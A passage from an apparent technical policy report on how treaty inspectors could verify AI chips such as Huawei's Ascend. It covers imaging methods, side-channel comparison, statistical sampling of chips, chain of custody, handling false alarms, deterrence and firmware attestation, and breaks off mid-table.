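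Laminography avoids this problem by tilting the axis on which the chip turns, so that the beam always crosses the flat chip at an angle. The Swiss team used it in 2019 on a chip made with a 16 nm process and reached a resolution of 18.9 nm. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) report in *Chip Scan* that scanning a circle 40 µm across took 60 hours at full resolution, while a square of 300 by 300 µm took 30 hours at 500 nm. They also put a false wiring pattern into a copy of the design file, and their software found the mismatch with the X-ray image.

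By 2024 the team had reached a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip from a 7 nm-class process, the same class as SMIC's. The beam wobbles slightly during a long exposure and blurs the image, so the researchers took bursts of short exposures and corrected for the movement. Collecting the data took 40 hours, but Physics Today (2024) reports that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could cut this to about one hour.

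The method captures about 14,000 resolution elements a second, each a cube roughly 4 nm wide. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre of circuitry 4 µm deep would take about 140 years. If the upgrade makes imaging 40 times faster, it would still take three and a half years, which is too slow for inspecting a whole chip. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection and plan to speed them up by exploiting the flat layers that make up chips.

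Coarser X-ray images are much quicker to make. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source in Illinois that forms images with an X-ray lens. It scanned a 20 by 20 µm area in about a minute at a resolution of roughly 50 nm. A square millimetre would take about 42 hours at that pace, not counting aligning the sample by hand, which currently takes much longer than the scan itself.

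A resolution of 50 nm is good enough for the thicker upper wires but not for the lowest wires on SMIC's N+3 process, which repeat every 32.5 nm. The number of X-ray photons needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, as Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) explain in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. Going from 50 nm to 10 nm therefore takes 5^4, or 625, times as many photons. With the same beam, the 42 hours would become three years. Nikitin and colleagues hope that better optics will eventually give 10 nm images within seconds.

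Turning the measurements into an image can take even longer than making them. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, scanning a 25 by 93 µm piece of a 16 nm chip took 12.5 hours, and the first step of the standard reconstruction took 362 hours on eight GPUs. Newer GPUs and better algorithms should shorten the reconstruction.

China would not have to rely on Western synchrotrons. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (Argyriou, 2026) reports that China's High Energy Photon Source is now operating and competes directly with the best American and European machines. Researchers there have imaged a test pattern, though not a chip, at a resolution below 8 nm (*Sub-8-nm-resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections*, 2026).

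### Whether the chip still works afterwards

Researchers call these methods non-destructive because the sample survives the scan, but the chip may no longer work. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) states that its chip stops working during preparation, though the measurement can be repeated. The chip in Illinois was a bare piece of silicon 2 millimetres square and 0.2 millimetres thick. *LamNI* reports that the Swiss laminography instrument can cover an area of up to 12 by 12 millimetres, while a computing die in the Ascend 950 is about 20 millimetres on each side.

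High-resolution X-rays are therefore mainly useful for chips that inspectors have already taken out of service. Unlike delayering, they don't destroy the evidence, so if an American laboratory finds a suspicious circuit in a scan, a Chinese laboratory can scan the same piece of silicon to check the finding. Holler and colleagues say their microscope can also detect the trace elements implanted to make transistors, which might expose changes that don't alter the visible pattern.

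Inspectors could use coarser X-ray machines on chips that must be returned to use. Levine and colleagues note that commercial laboratory systems readily produce images with micrometre resolution. That is fine enough to count the dies in a sealed package and look for parts that aren't in the approved drawing, but much too coarse to check the circuits. Inspectors would also have to limit the dose, since X-rays can damage electronics.

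### X-rays in an ordinary laboratory

Synchrotrons are scarce, and governments may not want to send sensitive chips to one. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt et al., 2024) describes a laboratory alternative, built by American researchers, that occupies a space of 1.65 by 1.3 metres. An electron beam strikes a platinum film 100 nm thick on the back of the thinned chip, producing X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuits, so a detector 75 mm away receives a greatly magnified shadow.

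The machine resolved wires 160 nm wide in a chip made with an old 130 nm process. Imaging 100 square micrometres took 20 days, including pauses, so a square millimetre would take almost 550 years at that rate. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that a commercial X-ray camera could be about 850 times faster, which would cut the time to roughly eight months. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a test confirming that a camera of this kind can still image 160 nm features. The lowest wires on an N+3 chip are about a tenth as wide, so these machines are still far from being able to check an Ascend die.

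The images also contained many small metal squares that were missing from the design file. The factory adds these squares to keep each layer even during polishing. Treaty inspectors would need a layout that includes them, or they would have nothing to compare with a large part of the metal on each layer.

### Infrared light and diamond sensors

Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little beyond 1,000 nm, so inspectors can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew Huang described a cheap way to do this, called IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), which works while the chip is still on its circuit board. He later worked on a small security chip, the Baochip-1x, whose package leaves the back of the silicon exposed so that its owner can inspect it this way.

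Large AI chips usually sit face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler. Inspectors would have to remove the cooler and any lid, but would not have to cut the chip. The limit is the wavelength. The smallest detail a microscope can separate is about

*d* = *λ* / (2 × *NA*)

where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With *λ* = 1,100 nm and *NA* = 0.8, *d* is about 700 nm. Standard cells on a 7 nm-class chip are only about 250 nm tall, so several would blur together. Infrared photographs could still show whether a die has the right number of computing cores, the right memory blocks and no large block that the design leaves out. A small hidden circuit would be invisible.

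Magnetic imaging measures the current in a chip's circuits rather than their appearance. The instrument in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* uses a small diamond with defects near its surface, each a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal. The defects glow red under green light. Microwaves of a particular frequency dim the glow, and a magnetic field shifts that frequency. A camera can therefore map the field across the diamond, and the map shows where current is flowing in the chip's power wiring. An added circuit alters the current, which changes the map.

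The diamond images an area of 3.7 by 3.7 millimetres in one to five minutes, at a resolution of 5 to 10 µm. A die the size of the Ascend 950's would need about 30 positions, which would take between half an hour and two and a half hours. But the researchers first opened the chip's package to bring the diamond close to the wiring, because distance blurs the image. On a chip that sits face down, the power wiring is on the far side of the silicon, which may be most of a millimetre thick, so the image would be much coarser unless inspectors thinned the silicon.

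The table compares the methods. The times per square millimetre exclude preparation and reconstruction and, except for infrared and magnetic imaging, are extrapolated from much smaller scans.

| Method | Smallest detail | Time per mm² | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron ptychography, 2024 | 4 nm | About 140 years | Out of service |
| Synchrotron laminography, 2019, fine scan | 19 nm | About 5.5 years | Out of service |
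| Synchrotron laminography, 2019, coarse scan | 500 nm | About 14 days | Out of service |
| Synchrotron X-ray microscope, 2025 | 50 nm | About 42 hours | Out of service |
| Laboratory X-ray microscope, 2023 | 160 nm | About 550 years | Out of service |
| Infrared photography | About 700 nm | Seconds | Working, with cooler removed |
| Diamond magnetic imaging | 5 to 10 µm | 4 to 22 seconds | Working, with package opened |

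The infrared time assumes a 12-megapixel camera with pixels covering 0.3 µm each, which photographs about a square millimetre at a time. A 91-beam SEM takes five to ten minutes per square millimetre for each layer. Dorschel and colleagues similarly find that non-destructive imaging so far either needs a synchrotron or lacks resolution. No method in the table lets inspectors check every cell of an advanced chip and then return the chip to the data centre.

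### Testing what the chip does

Functional tests check how a chip's circuits behave rather than how they look. Inspectors give the chip inputs and compare its outputs with those of a simulation of the approved design. To test a governance feature, they could try to start the chip with unapproved firmware to confirm that the chip does not start, let a licence expire to confirm that the chip slows down or stops, and run a known number of operations to check whether the usage counter rises by the right amount. These tests take little time and need no laboratory, so inspectors could run them on every chip in a data centre.

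These tests are good at finding missing or broken features, but poor at finding a backdoor that responds only to a rare input, because they are unlikely to try that input. Random testing would miss the hidden exception in the usage counter for the same reason.

*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rare conditions occur more often during testing. It is meant for a buyer of finished commercial processors who has neither the design nor a trustworthy chip for comparison. The method starts with an open-source processor that follows the same or similar instructions. Ordinary programs run on a simulation of that processor, and software identifies the internal signals that seldom change. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes programs intended to trigger the corresponding events. When a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

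The researchers applied the resulting programs to two other processors. They looked at events with a rarity score of 5% or less, where the score reflects how often a signal takes its less common value or changes at all. The programs triggered 253 of 304 such events (about 83%) on one processor and 86 of 101 (about 85%) on the other. For triggers that require a combination of events, coverage ranged from about 60% to nearly 100% across different parts of the first processor.

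This is a promising way to choose tests, but the two "commercial" processors were open-source designs running in simulation and were far simpler than an AI chip. Inspectors may also trigger an event without noticing the result, since a backdoor might alter a value they aren't checking. The method also needs a similar open design, whereas Huawei's AI cores use their own instructions. If Huawei disclosed the approved design, inspectors could look for its rare events directly, without a substitute.

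### Comparing power, emissions and delay

An extra circuit can reveal itself even if nothing triggers it, because it still draws some current. Inspectors can have two chips run the same program and compare three things:

- The total power that each chip draws from moment to moment.
- The electromagnetic emissions from different parts of the chip, which a small probe picks up just above the surface.
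- The time that signals take to pass through particular circuits, since an added gate or a longer wire causes a delay.

No two chips are identical, which makes these tests difficult. Slight differences in transistor width or wire thickness make one chip run faster or use more power than another from the same wafer. Temperature and age also affect speed and power use. Repeating a measurement averages out instrument noise but doesn't remove real differences between chips.

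Suppose power use normally varies between chips with a standard deviation of 3%, a typical distance from the average. The security module uses 0.1% of the chip's power, and a hidden circuit raises the module's use by a tenth. The chip's total rises by just 0.01%, far too little to notice on any single chip. Inspectors could compare the averages of two groups, one sound and one altered, but for the difference to stand out by three standard errors each group would need

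*n* = 18 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

chips, where *σ* is the normal variation and *δ* is the change. With *σ* = 3% and *δ* = 0.01%, *n* is 1.62 million, which is more Ascend chips than Huawei ships in a year at its recent rate.

The same hidden circuit is much easier to detect if inspectors measure only the module. It raises the module's own power use by 10%, more than three times the normal variation if that is also 3% for the module. Probes and magnetic images that isolate one part of a chip can therefore be more useful than a power meter. Inspectors still have to know where to look, and a bypass outside the module could be anywhere on the die.

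*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* gives detection rates for magnetic images. The researchers used a programmable chip, whose circuits they could rearrange, and compared its normal configuration with versions that contained hidden circuits. Software sorted the images into groups without labels showing which configuration each came from. The "artificial" circuits in the table are simple ones the team made in different sizes, while the others come from the public Trust-Hub collection.

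| Hidden circuits | Altered images missed | Sound images flagged | Images left unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger artificial circuits | 9.8% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| All artificial circuits | 36.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Trust-Hub circuits | 2% | 3% | 10% |

The smallest circuit the software detected had a trigger 0.5% the size of the encryption circuit around it. The Trust-Hub averages exclude that case because its trigger lay outside the diamond's field of view.

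These are good results for circuits that were not yet active, but all the images came from a single physical chip. They therefore don't reflect the normal variation between chips, which is the main obstacle in practice. The researchers planned to test several chips later. Until someone does, the 2% miss rate is best read as what the sensor can achieve under favourable conditions, and it does not predict the miss rate for Ascend chips that have spent three years in different servers.

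### Finding a chip to compare against

All of these comparisons need a reference chip, and nobody can readily supply one when the manufacturer is untrusted. Taking a chip apart can show that it matches the approved layout, but the chip can't be used for comparison afterwards. Inspectors can get round this by measuring chips before taking some of them apart.

1. They choose a batch of chips from the data centre, say 1,000, and measure the power use, emissions and delays of each one.
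2. They draw 20 of the 1,000 at random, once all the measurements are complete.
3. They take those 20 apart and compare their circuits with the approved layout.
4. If all 20 match, the earlier measurements of those 20 chips show what a sound chip looks like.
5. They compare the other 980 with that range, and take apart any that fall outside it.

The order matters because an operator that knew in advance which 20 chips the inspectors would destroy could make sure that those were sound. The remaining 980 can return to service if the measurements did not require opening or thinning them.

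*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* proposes a version that requires taking apart fewer chips. Software groups chips with similar measurements, and inspectors take apart one chip from each group. If that chip is sound, they treat the whole group as sound. In one demonstration with four configurations, the software grouped the two sound ones together and put each altered one in its own group.

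Checking only one chip from each group is risky when the sorting is imperfect. Across all the artificial circuits, more than a third of the altered images were grouped with the sound ones. An inspector who happened to check a sound chip from such a group would wrongly clear the altered chips in it. Checking several chips from each group would help, particularly in the largest group, where a few altered chips would be easiest to miss.

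Both versions assume that the imaging is reliable, which it may not be if the design contains look-alike cells. They also assume that the destroyed chips cover the normal range of variation. Twenty chips from one month's production would be a poor guide to chips from another factory or year, so inspectors might need a separate reference for each. Finally, both versions assume that the operator cannot interfere with the measurements or swap a chip afterwards.

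The most important assumption is that an altered chip will measure differently from a sound one. If the alteration is too small to detect, the 980 measurements add nothing, and inspectors know only what they learned about the batch from destroying 20 chips. They could test this assumption by running the same measurements on programmable chips with harmless added circuits of known sizes. The results would only roughly indicate what the instruments can detect in an AI chip, which draws far more power and has far more activity that could hide a small change.

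Even with a good reference chip, comparison shows only that the rest of the batch resembles chips that match the approved design, so it can't reveal a backdoor in the design itself.

### Checking declared performance

Inspectors also have to check how fast a chip really is. They can estimate a lower bound by running the chip and an upper bound by counting its arithmetic units.

Inspectors can establish a minimum figure for a chip's speed by timing it on a large calculation. Multiplying two square matrices of *N* rows and columns takes about 2*N*³ operations by the usual method. With *N* = 16,384, that is 8.8 trillion operations, so a chip that finishes in 0.044 seconds can do at least about 200 trillion a second. Inspectors should use their own clock, since a false clock inside the chip could understate its speed. They should also run the test on a chip of known performance, such as an Nvidia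 H100, to check that the program and the timing work.

A test like this gives only a lower bound on the chip's top speed, and the inspected state has a motive to make the chip look slow. Firmware might limit the speed, or Huawei might supply poorly tuned software. Inspectors therefore need to write their own programs and check the firmware.

For the upper limit they need images. Baker and colleagues' idea of using scans to find the number of operations per clock tick leads to a simple formula:

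peak speed = *U* × 2 × *f*

where *U* is the number of units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per tick, and *f* is the number of ticks per second. Suppose the images show 32 cores with 4,096 such units each. At a billion ticks a second, the chip could do at most

32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 262 trillion operations a second.

If the timed test gives 200 trillion, delays in fetching data from memory could plausibly explain the gap of 62 trillion. If it gives only 130 trillion, about half the capacity is unaccounted for. The maker may have switched off faulty cores, which is normal, or it may be hiding good ones. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) can show how the units work on a few chips that are destroyed in the process, and infrared photographs could then confirm that chips in service have the same number of cores.

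The declaration also has to state the number format, because many AI chips can do two or four times as many operations when they use numbers with fewer bits. A chip that complies with a limit for 16-bit numbers might greatly exceed it with 4-bit ones, so inspectors should time each format separately.

Clock speed is the weakest part of the calculation because firmware can often change it after an inspection. Inspectors can measure the current speed by timing a program that takes a known number of ticks, or by detecting the clock's regular electromagnetic signal. A cautious inspector would also raise the clock on some sample chips until they overheated or began making errors, and use the highest reliable speed as *f*. In the example, a chip that still worked at 1.5 billion ticks a second would have a peak of 393 trillion operations a second. Inspectors would then have to count it at that higher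 figure, unless the treaty required a lock on the clock that the operator cannot remove.

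## How many chips to sample, and how to read the results

Inspectors can take apart only a small fraction of a fleet. They need a sample large enough to include some altered chips, if there are any, and then have to work out what the results imply about the chips still running.

### The chance of catching at least one

Let *f* be the share of chips that the inspected state has altered, and *d* the chance that inspection recognises an altered chip. If inspectors pick one chip at random, they catch an alteration only if the chip is altered and they recognise it, which has a probability of *f* × *d*. The chance that they find nothing is 1 − *fd*. If they examine *n* chips, the chance that they find nothing in any of them is (1 − *fd*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

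*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

Solving for the sample size gives

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *fd*)

rounded up to a whole chip. The table applies this to a fleet of a million chips and a 95% chance of catching at least one, with each chip priced at $20,000.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Sample needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $6 million |
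| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | $60 million |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | $12 million |

Imaging time is a bigger problem than price. At the 91-beam microscope's average speed in continuous use, 30 images of a 1 square millimetre security module take 2.5 to 5 hours, so one microscope could image the module on all 299 chips in one to two months. Imaging both computing dies of all 299 chips this way would take the same microscope roughly 75 to 150 years. Inspectors could sensibly image the module on every sampled chip and the whole dies on only a few.

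The formula assumes that inspectors put each chip back before drawing the next. This makes almost no difference when the sample is a tiny part of the fleet. For a million chips with 1,000 altered, the formula gives 2,995 samples and the exact answer is 2,990. The assumption matters a lot in a small facility. If a facility has 100 chips and one is altered, the formula gives 299 samples, about three times the number of chips there, while the right answer is 95.

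Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, derives an exact formula for a plan to check satellites for hidden nuclear weapons. It carries over directly to chips. With *N* chips, *A* of them altered, the chance that a sample of *n* reveals nothing is

Σ *H*(*j*) × (1 − *d*)^*j*, where *H*(*j*) = C(*A*, *j*) × C(*N* − *A*, *n* − *j*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here *H*(*j*) is the chance that the sample contains exactly *j* altered chips, C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the sum covers every possible *j*.

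The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, calculates sample sizes with an approximation that already allows for small stocks. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation reduces the IAEA's sample size by at most three. They think this is still worthwhile when samples are expensive, as AI chips are.

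### How many chips a cheat would need

The sample size depends on how many altered chips would be worth catching. Koopmanschap and Barten describe agreements built around a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Dividing that threshold by the amount of computing one chip can do in the relevant period gives the number of chips needed to cheat. The next table shows how the sample size for a fleet of a million chips varies with this number, assuming inspection recognises every altered chip.

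| Altered chips | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (top of Baker's range for a serious violation) | 29 |
| 10,000 (bottom of that range) | 299 |
| 1,000 | 2,990 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling works well against a hidden training run, which needs thousands of chips. It works much less well against running a finished model for a forbidden purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that such use takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident. Sampling is close to useless against a leak. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system, and no affordable sample will find one compromised chip among a million.

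Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so inspectors have a 63% chance of catching the batch. Their footnote mislabels the formula for the 63% figure as the chance that none is sampled. Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, their chance of catching a change that only imaging can reveal would fall from 63% to about 10%.

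Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching an alteration that stays in the fleet. If 0.1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of catching one, but five annual samples of that size have a 78% chance. Annual sampling may still be too slow if the hidden training run takes six months.

Larger fleets require more samples because a violation takes a fixed number of chips, which become a smaller share of the total. Baker assumed a deliberately high stock of 2.5 billion chips and calculated that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA's physical inventories cover very roughly 140,000 items a year. His inspectors look for tampering and leave the chips usable, whereas destroying even 58,000 Ascend chips a year would cost over $1 billion.

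*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar mathematics to chips that log occasional snapshots of the model they are training. With ten million chips in existence and a training run that would occupy 4,030 Nvidia H100s for a year, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. The paper also notes that a government could spread one run over several companies so that each company's share looks small. Inspectors should therefore sample from all the state's declared chips together and base the sample size on that total.

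### When more samples do not help

The formula assumes that each altered chip in the sample gives inspectors an independent chance to notice the alteration. That is reasonable if they miss changes because of dust or a badly polished layer, since these problems differ from chip to chip. But if the state has swapped one standard cell for another that looks identical under the microscope, inspectors who miss the swap on one chip will miss it on all of them.

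Let *v* be the chance that the change is of a kind inspectors can see. If they always recognise visible changes and never recognise invisible ones, the formula becomes

*P* = *v* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*]

No sample can raise *P* above *v*. The table assumes that 1% of chips are altered and compares two situations in which inspection works half the time.

| Chips sampled | Separate 50% chance on each altered chip | 50% chance that the change is invisible on every chip |
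|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 299 | 78% | 48% |
| 598 | 95% | 50% |
| 2,995 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The real situation could be worse, because a state would choose its changes carefully. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, notes that attackers can test their methods in secret on replicas of the verification system. A state that makes its own chips has many to practise on, and could buy a similar microscope.

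Once the sample is reasonably large, money is better spent on a different method than on more chips. Inspectors could image the wiring from the front as well as the transistors from the back, use a second laboratory with its own software, or bar look-alike cells from the design.

Correlation between chips can also help inspectors. If every chip carries the same mask change and inspectors are sure to recognise it, one sample is enough to catch it. If they have an independent 50% chance of recognising it on each chip, five samples give a 97% chance of catching it. For this kind of change, examining a handful of chips very thoroughly is better than examining hundreds quickly.

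Suppose a fleet comes from 20 equal batches and the factory has altered every chip in one of them. Inspectors would need to draw 59 chips at random from the whole fleet for a 95% chance of including an altered one. If they instead took one chip from each batch, 20 chips would be certain to include one. That certainty depends on accurate records of which chip came from which batch, so inspectors should add some chips chosen without using the records.

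Inspectors can also combine cheap and expensive tests. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes using increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples, in line with IAEA practice. Suppose a power test recognises only 2% of altered chips, and 1% of the fleet is altered. Running the test on 10,000 chips has an 86% chance of catching at least one altered chip. Taking apart another 150 chips raises the combined chance to 97%, as long as the two methods do not miss the same changes. That is a higher chance than taking apart 299 chips without a power test, and it destroys half as many.

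### Drawing the chips and keeping custody of them

All these calculations fail if the operator can influence which chips the inspectors examine. The inspected state should therefore register every chip before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will examine. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, proposes registering a whole batch publicly and then using a public source of random numbers to select the sample.

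Two rival states could also produce the random number themselves. Each state picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it, which commits the state to that number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a formula agreed in advance combines them to select the chips. Neither can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. A state could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

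The time between the draw and the inspectors' arrival should be short. Under its stronger agreements, the IAEA can access some nuclear sites at two hours' notice, down from 24. For chips, Baker proposes requiring data centres to keep each one for a minimum period, so that an operator could not claim that the selected chips had just left. Inspectors would also watch the exits, in case someone moved chips out of a room before it was inspected.

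Inspectors check each chip's serial number when they collect it, though this would not catch a chip with a copied number. If the operator does not want inspectors in the building, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests removing any storage that holds sensitive data and then taking the chips to a neutral site. Both states could put their own seals on the container and film it throughout the journey.

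Chemical weapons inspectors have a well-tested way to handle disputed samples. According to *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and reserve five for analysis elsewhere. If off-site analysis is needed, at least two independent laboratories do it.

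A chip cannot be divided into identical samples like a liquid, so inspectors could draw three chips from each selected batch, giving one to a laboratory in each state and keeping the third under joint seal. If a laboratory finds an alteration in one chip, the other two can confirm it if the whole batch was altered, but not if only that chip was.

According to the workshop notes, a laboratory that reports an altered circuit may already have destroyed the evidence, and a chip that no longer works can't use its secret key to prove which chip it was. The notes suggest stopping partway through the analysis or carrying it out in public, like a recount of votes. For a treaty, staff from both states could watch the technicians remove each layer and receive the raw images immediately. The technicians would stop at anything suspicious and leave that layer in place for the other laboratory.

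The laboratories also need testing. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests to keep its status, and that these cover the chain of custody as well as the analysis. The workshop notes propose secretly including some chips known to be altered. It would be safer to use an edited design file instead, like those Puschner and colleagues' red team used. A laboratory that missed the planted differences would have to repeat its recent work.

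Using laboratories in both states also prevents either side from controlling the result, but the laboratories could easily disagree. The agreement should not let the inspected state's laboratory veto a finding. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party bodies for verification, and one of these could examine the sealed chip when the two laboratories disagree.

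### What to do with a suspicious result

False alarms are almost certain in a large sample. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports 1% of sound chips as altered. If it examines 299 sound chips, it will report about three of them on average, with a 95% chance of reporting at least one. A treaty would not last long if every such report counted as a violation.

Other inspection systems plan for false alarms. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes IAEA plans in which a measurement that differs too much from the declared value raises an alarm, and inspectors then investigate the cause. Huber expects at most about ten false alarms from checking 7,852 satellites, and would send a spacecraft to look more closely at each flagged satellite.

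False alarms are far more common for individual cells. The public 28 nm test produced hundreds. A reviewer can dismiss many by looking at the image. For the rest, the laboratory can clean the surface, photograph it again at higher resolution and check the same place on another chip from the batch. If the second chip looks normal, the likely cause is dirt or a random defect, although the factory may have printed the two chips with different masks.

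Reviewers who recheck flagged chips sometimes dismiss a real change. If software flags 90% of altered chips and reviewers confirm 90% of those, *d* is 81%, and the sample needed to catch alterations in 1% of chips rises from 299 to 369.

The number of unexplained results is also evidence. If trials on chips known to be sound suggest that a laboratory should report three unexplained results in a sample of this size, chance alone would lead it to report twelve or more in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. A report of twelve would therefore mean that something had gone wrong, though the cause might be innocent, such as a bad batch of polishing fluid.

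### Telling a defect from a deliberate change

Random manufacturing defects usually look like damage, such as a gap in a wire, two wires touching, or a missing via, and they differ from one chip to the next. If every chip has a perfectly formed cell of the wrong type in the same place, somebody put it in the design files or on a mask.

There may be a good reason for an undeclared change. Chip companies often correct late bugs by changing a few masks, and an engineer could forget to tell the inspectors. The agreement could require the inspected state to declare every revision before production, so that an undeclared change breaks the rules whatever its purpose. *Trusted Integrated Circuits*, from the American defence research agency DARPA, describes an agency programme that similarly aimed to detect any change to a chip, not only trojans. Inspectors would still want to know whether the change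 affects a governance feature, which they can check by adding it to the approved netlist and running the proofs again.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains that a cheating state has less to fear from inspection if it can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if the inspecting state treats every fault as cheating. The draft proposes that both states test the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and that they agree on a series of investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. It leaves the details of that procedure open.

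Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful steps. Inspectors would begin by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both states. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could investigate the suspect site or batch more intensively. For chips, this might mean sampling 59 more from the same batch. If 5% of the batch were altered, that sample would have a 95% chance of including another altered chip. Inspectors could then demand more intrusive access or, in an emergency, insist that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters until the investigation ended.

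Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for findings that remain ambiguous. Without them, a state could commit many small violations, each with a plausible excuse. But an honest state with a careless factory would face the same penalties, so they should start small and grow if the ambiguous findings recur. Extra inspections already work a little like a penalty, because they take the state's time and chips, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

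### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

A clean sample never proves that a fleet is sound. NAPPO, a North American plant protection body, makes the same point about pest inspections, where sampling can show only that an infestation is below a certain level. How sure inspectors can be after a clean sample also depends on what they believed beforehand, so a 95% chance of catching a cheat doesn't make them 95% sure there isn't one. If they thought there was an even chance that the state had altered 1% of its chips, 299 clean results would reduce that chance to about 5%. If they also thought there was an even chance that their tests could not detect any alteration, the same results would reduce it only to about 34%.

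Deterrence can work with much weaker evidence than this. The same working draft uses the idea of a covert adversary, an attacker who wants to cheat but also needs to avoid discovery. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would lose four times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 25% should deter it. If 1% of the chips are altered and inspection is reliable, sampling 29 chips is enough to exceed that threshold, while a 95% chance of detection requires 299. Similarly, in Huber's satellite example, inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would give a state that had hidden five warheads a 37% risk of discovery, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it.

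A state that does not mind discovery can keep trying until something works. One that has to stay hidden must avoid detection on every sampled chip, in every round and against every method, because inspectors need to catch it only once. Inspectors can also keep some sampled chips under joint seal and examine them years later with better microscopes, when a change that was invisible at first may be obvious.

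Nobody knows how much a state would gain or lose by cheating, however. A state that expected a secret AI programme to give it a decisive military lead might accept a very high risk of discovery, especially if it could finish before the inspectors did. It might also doubt that the other side would impose a serious penalty over a few microscope images. If its rehearsals had convinced it that inspectors could not see the change, it would think detection very unlikely, however many chips they sampled.

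## Keys, firmware and proof that each chip is genuine

A chip can match its approved design in every layer and still send false reports if the inspected state has a copy of the chip's private key or can sign new firmware that miscounts. Inspectors also need to know that the chips in the racks are the same kind as the ones they took apart.

### Attestation step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) uses driver code, patents and company talks to reconstruct how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, a chip already in wide use.

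1. **Key creation.** During manufacture, the maker burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that it can set only once. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. **Measured start-up.** The first code to run comes from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter later. It checks the next piece of firmware before letting it run. The chip then mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key.
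3. **Certificate check.** The customer's software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others.
4. **Signed report.** The chip uses the attestation key to sign a report with 64 records, which include hashes of its firmware and settings.
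5. **Comparison.** The software downloads reference values from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, the chip fails.

Nvidia creates the identity, signs the firmware, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. This is fine for a customer who distrusts only the data centre. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It calls the party that vouches for a device, usually the manufacturer, the endorser. One of its five authors works for Huawei, so the two states would at least share these terms.

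*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for Huawei's chips. The maker embeds a root key during manufacture, signs the keys that the chip derives from it, and signs the firmware. The design assumes that nobody can extract the root key from the chip, but this does not protect against a maker that kept a copy.

The table shows where a maker under the inspected state's control could interfere.

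| Step | What the maker could do | Remedy |
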